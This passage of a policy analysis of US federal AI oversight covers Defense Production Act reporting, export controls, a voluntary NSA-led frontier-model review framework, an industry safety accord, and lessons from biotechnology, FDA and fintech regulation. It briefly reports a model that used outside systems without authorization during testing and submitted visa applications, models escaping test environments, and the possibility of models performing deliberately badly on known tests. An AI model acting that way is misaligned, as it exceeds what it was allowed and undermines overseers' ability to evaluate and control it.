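- A company would notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report as well.
- BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover how it protected the weights from theft and what its safety tests had found, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in software.
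- In later quarters, the company would report any changes or confirm that there were none.

The reporting duty would have applied even to models that a company never exported, sold or finished. But BIS did not propose to require any particular test, so a company that had run few tests would have had little to report. It also did not propose to let officials stop a training run based on a company's answers.

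BIS never finalized the proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. No federal rule now requires developers to report a training run above 10^26 operations.

### Whether the information power is still in force

The statutory power did not depend on Biden's order, so it survived the revocation. But Congress has always given the Defense Production Act an expiration date, and has recently extended it for months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The information power is not in one of the few sections that never expire.

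The Senate Appropriations Committee's August text of a stopgap funding bill included a further extension of the Defense Production Act, to December 11, 2026 (*Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). Trump was still using the Act in October, to increase gasoline and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

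As of December 5, 2026, the information power is in force, but it expires in six days unless Congress acts. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If the Act lapses, the government might still be able to argue that the power survives, because Section 705 describes it as lasting for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But the expiration clause makes no exception for Section 705, so a company that received a demand during a lapse would have good reason to contest it.

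While the power lasts, BIS could send developers a survey without a new executive order, because it already uses the Act to survey defense suppliers. The administration has instead taken a less certain approach. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had used outside systems without authorization during testing, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, and the department processed none of them.

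The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but it named no penalty or means of enforcement. Section 705 is the most obvious way to make the reporting part of this obligation binding, if the government issued a proper demand. It would not support the repair part, because a power to obtain information does not include a power to order repairs.

### Models released only at home

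Export controls apply when something leaves the country, so a developer that trains a model in Texas, runs it there and sells access only to Americans needs no license. Selling access to foreign customers may not require one either, because BIS has generally not treated the use of software on an American server as an export of the software. The law does treat some transfers to foreign nationals inside the United States as exports, so BIS could restrict which employees handle the weights. That restriction would help prevent theft, but it would not affect what the model does for its American users.

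BIS could get somewhat further by attaching conditions to licenses. It could revive the control on weights and refuse to let a developer install its model in a data center abroad until CAISI had tested the model. American users of the same model would benefit too. But the developer could avoid the test by keeping the weights in the United States. The condition would also have to serve national security or foreign policy, the purposes of the 2018 Act. After the tariff case, BIS could not count on judges to read a statute about foreign commerce broadly if the condition's real aim was domestic safety.

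Open-weight models are a special case because publishing weights online makes them available worldwide. Export rules currently exempt most published software and technology. If BIS removed that exemption for powerful models, developers would need an export license to publish their weights at all, which would raise a First Amendment problem. In the 1990s the government required a license to post encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could. Weights are harder to defend as speech than code that a programmer can read, so the outcome for AI is uncertain.

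The Defense Production Act fits models released only in the United States much better than export controls do, because Section 705 covers any person, whether or not they export. The main legal dispute would be over the Act's purpose. Three points support the 2024 proposal. The military now depends on AI, a survey of the companies that make it resembles the industrial surveys BIS already conducts, and Congress left it to the president's "discretion" to decide what information is needed. The major questions doctrine is also less of a threat to the proposal because requiring reports is a much smaller step than forbidding a release.

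Opponents of the proposed reporting rule could argue that the Defense Production Act is about production, and that a permanent quarterly duty looks more like the start of a regulatory program than a study. The 2024 announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports that argument because it gives a regulatory purpose for the rule, saying the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability." A one-time survey focused on defense needs would be easier to uphold than the rule BIS proposed, but it would go out of date with the next generation of models.

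The government might also use the Act's priority power to order a developer to accept a contract for testing its model before serving other customers. But that would only give the government access to the model, and the developer could still release it. H.R. 7688 would also limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a routine testing program would no longer qualify.

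Commerce could therefore learn a good deal about a model that is never exported, because BIS could require its developer to hand over test results and CAISI's staff could interpret them. But the department has no comparable way to keep the model off the market.

### Promotion and regulation in one department

Many critics of giving Commerce more power over AI object to its mission of helping American companies sell more. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that the department's central role in promoting AI exports and trade, along with its work on international standards, is a reason to put a new laboratory there. But the same combination gives officials a motive to go easy on developers. If CAISI found that a leading American model could help someone make a pathogen, publishing the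 result could drive away foreign customers whom other Commerce officials were trying to win. CAISI has a similar conflict within its own duties, since it tests American models and also defends them against foreign regulation.

Chip exports show the pressure more directly. In March 2026 the department said it was discussing whether to formalize the approach it took in deals to send chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States, Freifeld reported. An official who trades licenses for investment has a reason to grant them that is unrelated to security. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported allegations by former officials that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. They also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick,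 so poor management could explain the alleged failures just as well as a conflict of missions.

The government has separated promotion from regulation before. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Commerce made a smaller change in 1987, when export control moved from the office that promoted trade to a separate bureau that became BIS. Both offices still report to the same secretary, so the move protected the staff's focus more than their independence.

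Developers share unreleased models with CAISI partly because it cannot punish them. If the center could fine a company for what it found, the company's lawyers would want to limit what its staff could see. This is a good reason to separate the testers from the enforcers, but both could still be in the same department. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a new office for AI security. The enforcers could then easily use CAISI's expertise, but both groups would be under a secretary whose job includes promoting sales of the models.

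## NSA, CISA and Treasury under the June 2026 executive order

CAISI is no longer the only part of the government that examines unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a process for the security agencies to examine models that are unusually good at hacking before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Trump had postponed the signing in May (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Participation is voluntary. Trump cited only his general authority as president, whereas Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their models.

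### Who does what

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's classified systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, defend their networks. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI developers. The Treasury already works with banks on cybersecurity, and banks are likely targets for anyone with a model that is good at hacking.

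| Task | Who is in charge | Whom they consult | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which models are covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA, others in the Defense Department | August 1 |
| Develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Commerce (through NIST) and White House officials | August 1 |
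| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | July 2 |
| Issue security directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | CISA | White House budget, national security and cyber officials | July 2 |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | Nobody named | None |

The National Cyber Director, who appears in most of these rows, is a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy. Commerce has a smaller role than one might expect, given that its CAISI had been testing models for almost two years.

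A covered frontier model is one that the government designates because of its advanced cyber capabilities. Trump did not define the term further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and left the threshold to the benchmark. The order is also unclear about whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), reads the order as having the director designate models, which is the sensible reading because somebody has to apply the threshold.

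### A hypothetical model from benchmark to release

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. The developer doesn't have to approach the government, but if it does, officials run the model through the benchmark. The benchmark's contents are classified, but a test of this kind might ask a model to find a flaw in a program, exploit it, and then move through a simulated company network. Officials may share their assessments "as appropriate," so the developer could learn that its model crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold is.

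The NSA's director then decides whether to designate the model. Designation only brings the model into the part of the framework that deals with early access, and it imposes no duty on the developer.

At that point the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order calls for protections against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders, but it doesn't specify whether officials would hold a copy of the model's weights or only use the model on the developer's servers. Holding the weights would let officials test the model without the company watching, but it would also give foreign spies a second place to steal them from. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

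During this time the developer and the government also choose trusted partners, who get the model before the public does. A power company or a large bank could use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. The 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order sets no minimum time between then and public release, even though the partners would have to do much of the fixing in that period.

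The partners could send the flaws they find to the clearinghouse, which the administration calls Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced it in July and said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Many companies can now scan the same software with AI at the same time, and its maintainers, often volunteers, may receive more reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws are real and decide which ones need fixing first. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury's 2027 budget did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse.

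Finally, the developer releases the model to the public. If officials had found on the twentieth day that the model could disable a common type of water-plant controller, they could have warned the controller's manufacturer and asked the developer to delay the release, but the order gives them no way to make it wait.

In a similar case in June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on the administration's recommendation, according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," which goes well beyond helping to select trusted partners. Hours after OpenAI confirmed the limits, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited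 release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

### What Section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) bars officials from using the section on frontier models as authority to require a license, preclearance or permit. A license gives a company permission to operate, like the one required to run a nuclear plant. Preclearance is an agency's approval of a particular product before it goes on sale, which the FDA requires for many medical devices.

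Section 3(c) does not stop agencies from using powers that Congress granted them elsewhere, and Section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. If Commerce revived its export control on model weights, a developer could not use Section 3(c) as a defense. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, and Trump or a later president could delete the clause by signing another order. Deleting it would not create a licensing power, because only Congress can create one.

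Section 3(c) still matters in practice because it makes clear to officials and developers that refusing to take part is lawful. However, it may also make pressure harder to challenge, because a court may have no decision to review if a company agrees to a request. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

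### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, but the White House has not published it. An official confirmed to CBS News on August 3 that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Staff from the leading technology companies met officials the next day to review it.

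Most of what is public about the framework's coverage comes from three anonymous sources in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). They said the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions for classified and some other material. The government handed over 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed very little and argued that Trump was regulating AI while denouncing regulation. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported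 that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot be sure which developers have taken part since August. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted limits in June, and companies that attended the August meeting may have joined. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of participants or the name of any designated model.

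### Who leads

As far as the public record shows, no agency has openly contested the division of work, but it was unclear from the beginning. Washington Technology described the White House science office, NIST and CISA as setting up the benchmark, while the Congressional Research Service listed the NSA as the benchmark's lead agency and the Treasury as the framework's.

Since then the White House has taken more of the work for itself. It announced its Super Intelligence Force in the fall without CISA. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security without the agency. CISA's absence is a serious gap because it already has relationships with the utilities and hospitals that would have to install the fixes. A White House office has also asked CAISI staff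 for informal reports, and CAISI has no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

A White House office can settle disputes between agencies quickly, which may help when a developer is waiting to release a model. But it puts decisions about early access close to a president who has praised some AI companies and attacked others.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed that day to rename AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people,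 but in federal documents it now means any AI.

The accord is two pages long and calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
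- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

Banks organize their risk controls similarly, but government examiners can inspect a bank's controls and order changes. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, gives no agency that power. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the ones their auditors may apply. The companies accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

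The accord covers more risks than the executive order, including biological and chemical risks and models that escape their test environments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such escapes before the signing. The accord is therefore a useful supplement to the order, but a company that skipped an audit would mostly risk embarrassment and perhaps an FTC deception case.

### The case for the security agencies

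The best reason to give this work to the NSA is that it knows things other agencies do not. Its staff find and exploit software flaws and know which ones foreign governments are using, so they can build tests around attacks that have never been public. Secrecy also protects the test, because developers cannot train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions they have never seen. Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. Companies can plan for public criteria more easily, but they can also design models to stay just below a threshold.

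The NSA has expertise but also a conflict of interest, because an agency that spies by exploiting software flaws sometimes has a reason to leave them open. The NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, until hackers obtained the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and published it in 2017. The WannaCry attack then used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Placing the clearinghouse in the Treasury reduces this problem, though the NSA helped to form the clearinghouse.

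The government is also a customer for the models it tests. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. A testing agency that wants to use a model itself has reasons to demand reliability but may not want to upset the supplier.

### The objections and the replies

Secrecy about anything other than the benchmark is hard to defend. Officials could publish who may take part, how they choose trusted partners and what happens after 30 days without revealing test questions. Those rules matter to competitors because a trusted partner gets a powerful tool before its rivals do. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the rules to be published, and that open-source developers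 were largely absent from the preview. Large companies that have read the rules can plan their releases around them, an advantage smaller companies don't have.

Because the order focuses on hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. There is a good argument for starting with cyber risk, because that is where a month of early access does the most good. Companies can patch software in that time, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine. CAISI can also test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order does not give any agency a duty to check for risks other than hacking.

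The reported exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. The administration can answer that open models have been less capable than the best closed ones, and that Chinese developers would not submit theirs, so the burden would fall only on American developers of open models. That answer will weaken if open models become good enough at hacking to cross the benchmark's threshold.

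The agencies also cannot stop a release under the order. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses, but an exporter of controlled lasers needs a license. The Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the voluntary approach the day after the signing, FedScoop reported. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration for mandatory standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

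The leading developers have mostly cooperated so far, and OpenAI's limits on GPT-5.6 show that a request can delay a release about as effectively as an order. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The June order could not have authorized that demand, and the Service's report does not identify another legal basis.

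The lack of formal power is therefore a problem for developers as well as the public. A statute requiring approval would normally set criteria and a deadline, and a company that failed to get approval could go to court. A developer that holds back a model because officials asked it to has none of those protections, and the public cannot check the officials' reasons.

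## Biotechnology's divided oversight and the reach of the FDA

Trump's June 2026 order set up a process for models that are good at hacking and left most other uses of AI to the agencies that already regulate them. The federal government made a similar choice about genetic engineering forty years earlier. The record since then shows how well several agencies can share oversight of a new general-purpose technology under laws Congress wrote for other things.

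### Old laws for a new technology

By the early 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to take the results from the laboratory into fields. In 1984 the Reagan administration asked a working group whether existing laws were adequate to regulate such products. The *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), issued by the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, concluded that they mostly were, although agencies needed some new requirements for engineered microbes. The office decided against seeking a new statute because existing laws would protect the public and give companies certainty sooner, and because no single law seemed to suit products as different as medicines, crops and pesticides.

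The federal biotechnology framework divides products by what they are for, not by how companies make them. The FDA reviews engineered drugs and most foods, the EPA reviews pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers plants and livestock. A drug made by engineered bacteria goes through the same review as any other drug. If two agencies have authority over the same product, one leads.

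The office called the result a "mosaic of existing federal law," and it soon drew criticism. Fogelman observed in a 1987 law journal article that Congress had designed none of these laws for biotechnology. The agencies' jurisdictions overlapped in some places and left gaps in others, and companies might seek out the most lenient reviewer.

### StarLink corn

StarLink was a corn variety that produced its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C. Three agencies reviewed it before farmers could plant it commercially. Taylor and Tick explain in *The StarLink Case* that the USDA considered whether the corn threatened other crops, the EPA evaluated the insecticide, and the FDA looked at the company's safety assessment of the rest of the plant.

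The EPA could not rule out that Cry9C, the protein in StarLink corn, would cause allergies, because it resisted heat and seemed slow to digest. So in May 1998 the agency approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol. The company had to get farmers to sign agreements to follow these limits. Corn grown within 660 feet of a StarLink field also had to be kept out of food, according to Uchtmann's *StarLink* (2002).

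These conditions did not suit the American grain trade, which routinely mixes corn from many farms. In September 2000 a coalition of food safety and environmental groups had taco shells tested and found StarLink's DNA in them. Kraft recalled the shells within days. The FDA, which polices food on the market, could not check the finding because it had no test for StarLink, and the EPA had not required the company to supply one. StarLink never covered even half of one percent of US corn acreage, yet its owner, Aventis, expected to spend $100 million buying back corn that had already left farms. A company executive said some growers had forgotten the restriction or never known about it.

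Each agency had done roughly what its statute required. The EPA set the conditions and the FDA was responsible for the food supply, but nobody had checked whether the grain trade could keep the two kinds of corn apart. An AI developer's terms of use have the same weakness, because they forbid certain uses but depend on a long chain of customers to comply.

In response to the episode, the EPA said in March 2001 that it would stop approving engineered crops for feed alone. That October it required companies selling other insect-resistant corn to hire independent surveyors to check on farmers. The damage seems to have been mostly economic. The FDA investigated reported allergic reactions and did not link them to StarLink, though the findings were not conclusive.

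### The salmon that counted as a drug

AquaBounty, a Massachusetts company, put DNA from two other fish into Atlantic salmon, which then grew to full size in about half the usual time. Congress wrote no statute for engineered animals, but the FDA's statute defines drugs to include articles, other than food, that are meant to affect "the structure or any function of the body" of people or animals. In 2009 the FDA announced that DNA inserted into an animal could meet this definition, and in November 2015 it approved AquaBounty's salmon as an animal drug.

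The FDA had relied on the same phrase when it tried to regulate cigarettes. It lost that case largely because Congress had passed separate tobacco laws, but Congress had passed no comparable laws on engineered animals. Environmental and fishing groups sued over the salmon, and in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the FDA's authority. He noted that the groups had not explained who else could regulate engineered animals, so a win for them would have left a "regulatory void." He relied on the statute's plain language rather than deference to the agency, so his reasoning should hold up after *Loper Bright*.

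The stretched definition of a drug later caused a legal problem. The FDA argued that a drug had only to be safe for the treated animal and the people who handle or eat it. On that view, environmental law required the FDA to study the danger to wild salmon, but the agency had to ignore the results when it decided on approval. Chhabria (2020), in *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al*, rejected this. He also faulted the FDA for not examining what would happen to wild salmon if the engineered fish escaped and established themselves in the wild, though it had carefully shown that this was unlikely. He sent the case back to the agency but left the approval in place, because revoking it would probably have meant destroying the fish, according to Food & Beverage Insider's *FDA ordered to reassess environmental impacts of genetically engineered salmon*.

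AquaBounty first approached the FDA in the 1990s, so it waited about twenty years for approval and five more for a court ruling on it. In December 2024 the company announced that it would close its last farm and cull the remaining fish (AquaBounty, 2024). The regulatory delay was only part of the cause. Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) reported that the company's supporters also blamed decades of campaigning against it.

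### Sixteen years to write a rule

The USDA based its part of the framework on a law against plant pests, organisms that injure plants. In 1987 its inspection service, APHIS, began to require authorization for engineered plants if developers had used genetic material from a plant pest. That covered most engineered plants, because the usual technique relied on such material. The USDA was therefore regulating crops by how developers made them, which the framework was supposed to avoid. As techniques changed, developers could escape review by not using genetic material from pests, whatever the new plant could do. Bills that define frontier models by training compute run the same risk, because developers may find ways to get the same abilities with less compute.

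APHIS knew about the problem. Congress gave the agency broader authority over harmful weeds in 2000, and in 2004 APHIS announced that it would revise its rules. It published a proposal in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It published another in January 2017 and withdrew it that November. The final rule, issued in 2020, did not use the authority over weeds. It based regulation on a plant's new trait instead of the method used to introduce it, and exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

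In December 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*. Citing *Loper Bright*, Judge James Donato held that Congress had left it to the USDA to decide how to use its authority over weeds. But he faulted APHIS for explaining for more than a decade why its old approach missed some weed risks, and then dropping the subject without saying why. APHIS had also assumed that conventionally bred crops pose acceptable risks, without addressing a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that rejected this assumption. A future AI regulator that changes course without adequate explanation could lose in the same way, even with a clear statute.

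Donato kept the exemptions for the 99 or more plants that were already exempt under the 2020 rule, but the older rules applied again to everything else. APHIS restarted the old procedures in stages, the last in March 2025 (*Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). In August 2026 the USDA used one of these procedures to deregulate an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). The college that developed the tree had first petitioned in 2020, but it caused part of the delay itself by mixing up two lines of trees.

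APHIS planned to replace the rules again in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In May, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether engineered organisms need separate rules at all.

### What the framework achieved

Defenders of the framework can point out that it gave companies a path to market as early as the 1980s, whereas a new statute might have taken years. Engineered varieties now make up more than 90 percent of the corn, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant. In 2016 the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier than other foods. The USDA said in May that in decades of reviews it had not found a distinct set of plant pest risks from engineering.

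The National Research Council likewise concluded in 2000 that the system had worked well for over a decade but could be improved, as Uchtmann notes. However, it published this in April, five months before StarLink turned up in taco shells. The safety record is better evidence, but it has two possible explanations. The reviews may have kept dangerous crops off the market, or engineered crops may have been less dangerous than people feared. If the second explanation is mostly true, the record is a poor guide to how divided oversight would handle a technology that is dangerous.

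### When software is a medical device

The FDA's authority over AI depends on a definition much like the one it used for the salmon. Medical devices include products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify, and Congress confirmed this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 by exempting only certain kinds of software from the definition. By 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

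"Intended use" means the purpose the seller objectively has in mind, which the FDA infers from labels, advertising, the company's statements and the product's design. Software sold to detect strokes on brain scans is therefore a device. The company usually has to show that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market, or go through a fuller review if there is none.

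A developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, sells a system that answers questions about nearly anything and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis. If users type in their symptoms and get a diagnosis, the medical purpose came from them. The developer's knowledge that people do this can be evidence of intent, but the FDA seldom builds a case on knowledge alone. That restraint is sensible up to a point, since otherwise search engines and medical textbooks might need FDA review too.

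But the approach leaves a lot of medical advice unreviewed. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That month it introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A product built around health is harder to describe as general-purpose, and a disclaimer does not bind the FDA. In July 2025 the agency warned Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized device, even though Whoop called it a wellness tool.

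The FDA has since become more permissive. The Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its recommendations and it does not analyze medical images. The FDA used to say that software offering a single recommendation did not qualify. In guidance revised in January 2026, it said it would not enforce the device rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA also accepted some blood pressure features as wellness tools. Commissioner Marty Makary said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information.

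This exemption covers software for professionals, so a chatbot sold to patients as a treatment for depression is still a device. In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers how to evaluate such a product. It had not yet authorized any generative AI device for mental health.

When a manufacturer builds a medical device on another company's general-purpose model, the FDA supervises the manufacturer. The agency's quality rules generally do not cover component suppliers, so the manufacturer has to check that the model works and watch for changes. A small company has little leverage over OpenAI or Google, which can update or retire a model at any time. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, but the manufacturer cannot plan changes that the model's developer makes.

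### The laboratory-test ruling

The FDA's recent attempt to regulate laboratory-developed tests would be a warning if the agency wanted to claim authority over general-purpose chatbots. Hospitals and commercial laboratories design these tests and run them in-house, for example to look for cancer mutations. The FDA had maintained since the 1990s that the tests were devices, but it rarely enforced the device rules against them. By 2024 it estimated that laboratories offered about 80,000 of them, and it worried that many gave unreliable results. That May it issued a rule to phase in its requirements over four years.

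Trade associations sued, and in March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the rule. The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article. Jordan held that this definition covers only physical products and that a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform. He added that Congress had regulated laboratories separately in 1988 and put a different agency in charge. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it formally withdrew the rule.

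The ruling threatens the FDA's existing authority over medical software less than it threatens new claims of authority, because the 2016 act plainly treats some software as a device. The FDA had left laboratories alone for decades, which did not help it persuade a court that it had always had the power to regulate their tests. Each year that the FDA treats health chatbots only as sources of information will make it harder to claim authority over them later. Congress could settle the question, but it had already considered a bill on laboratory tests and failed to pass it.

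### The case for and against oversight by sector

The best argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is that most harms depend on how AI is used, and these agencies already know their fields. They also have inspectors, established procedures and statutes that courts have interpreted. A single AI agency would have to learn medicine, lending and aviation, or keep consulting the agencies that know them. Dividing the work also limits the damage if one agency is captured by industry or makes a bad decision.

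The drawback is that each regulator sees only the uses it oversees, so the FDA and the banking agencies may each treat a flaw in the same model as a problem limited to its own field. They could share reports, as the biotechnology agencies agreed to share scientific information in 1986. But the FDA generally cannot make the developer explain what went wrong inside the model, and even the banking agencies, which have some authority over banks' vendors, can examine only the services those vendors provide to banks.

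Biotechnology also had a safeguard that AI lacks. The 1986 framework assumed that a product would go through substantial review and testing during research, before any company tried to sell it. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health had set rules for genetic engineering experiments that required containment and banned some experiments. Laboratories had to follow these rules to keep their federal funding. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, and no federal agency has comparable rules for training a model.

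Some of the most serious risks of a general-purpose AI model arise before anyone has built a product with it. When an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing in 2026, no sector regulator had a product to examine.

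## Financial technology: charters, crypto and bank vendors

The banking agencies have authority over banks' vendors, which could in principle include an AI developer whose model a bank uses. Financial regulators have also tried to fit new products into old statutes. Since 2016, one has tried to charter technology companies as banks, and two others have disputed which of them regulates cryptocurrency. The courts have settled neither question, and Congress has settled only part of the crypto dispute.

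### A bank charter for companies that take no deposits

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, grants charters to national banks under a law from the 1860s. A charter is valuable partly because it overrides many state laws. A national bank can lend across the country under the interest rate rules of its home state, while an online lender without a charter usually needs licenses from many states and must follow their interest rate limits. Many fintechs, companies that offer financial services through new technology, wanted a charter without becoming full banks.

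The law lets the OCC charter companies to carry on the "business of banking" but does not fully define the phrase. An OCC regulation requires a special-purpose bank to take deposits, pay checks or lend money. In July 2018 the OCC announced that it would accept applications from fintechs on this basis, including lenders that take no deposits. Such a lender would avoid deposit insurance and much of the supervision that comes with it.

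New York's Department of Financial Services sued, fearing that lenders would use the charter to escape the state's limits on interest rates and that it would lose the fees it collects from companies it supervises. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled for the state and set the OCC's decision aside. He found that the "business of banking" unambiguously requires taking deposits, so he did not defer to the agency's interpretation. Denerstein, Shapiro and Rokosky note in *Second Circuit Dismisses New York DFS Lawsuit* that his ruling gave state regulators more power.

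The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him on June 3, 2021, in *Lacewell v Office of Comptroller of Currency* (2021), because New York lacked standing and the dispute was not ripe. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury, and a dispute is ripe only when it no longer depends on events that may never happen. The OCC had not yet issued a charter under the policy, so New York had lost no fees and none of its borrowers had lost protection. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit orders dismissal for lack of standing* (2021) reports that the judges "express[ed] no view" on the meaning of the law. An association of state bank supervisors had already lost two similar lawsuits because it sued too early.

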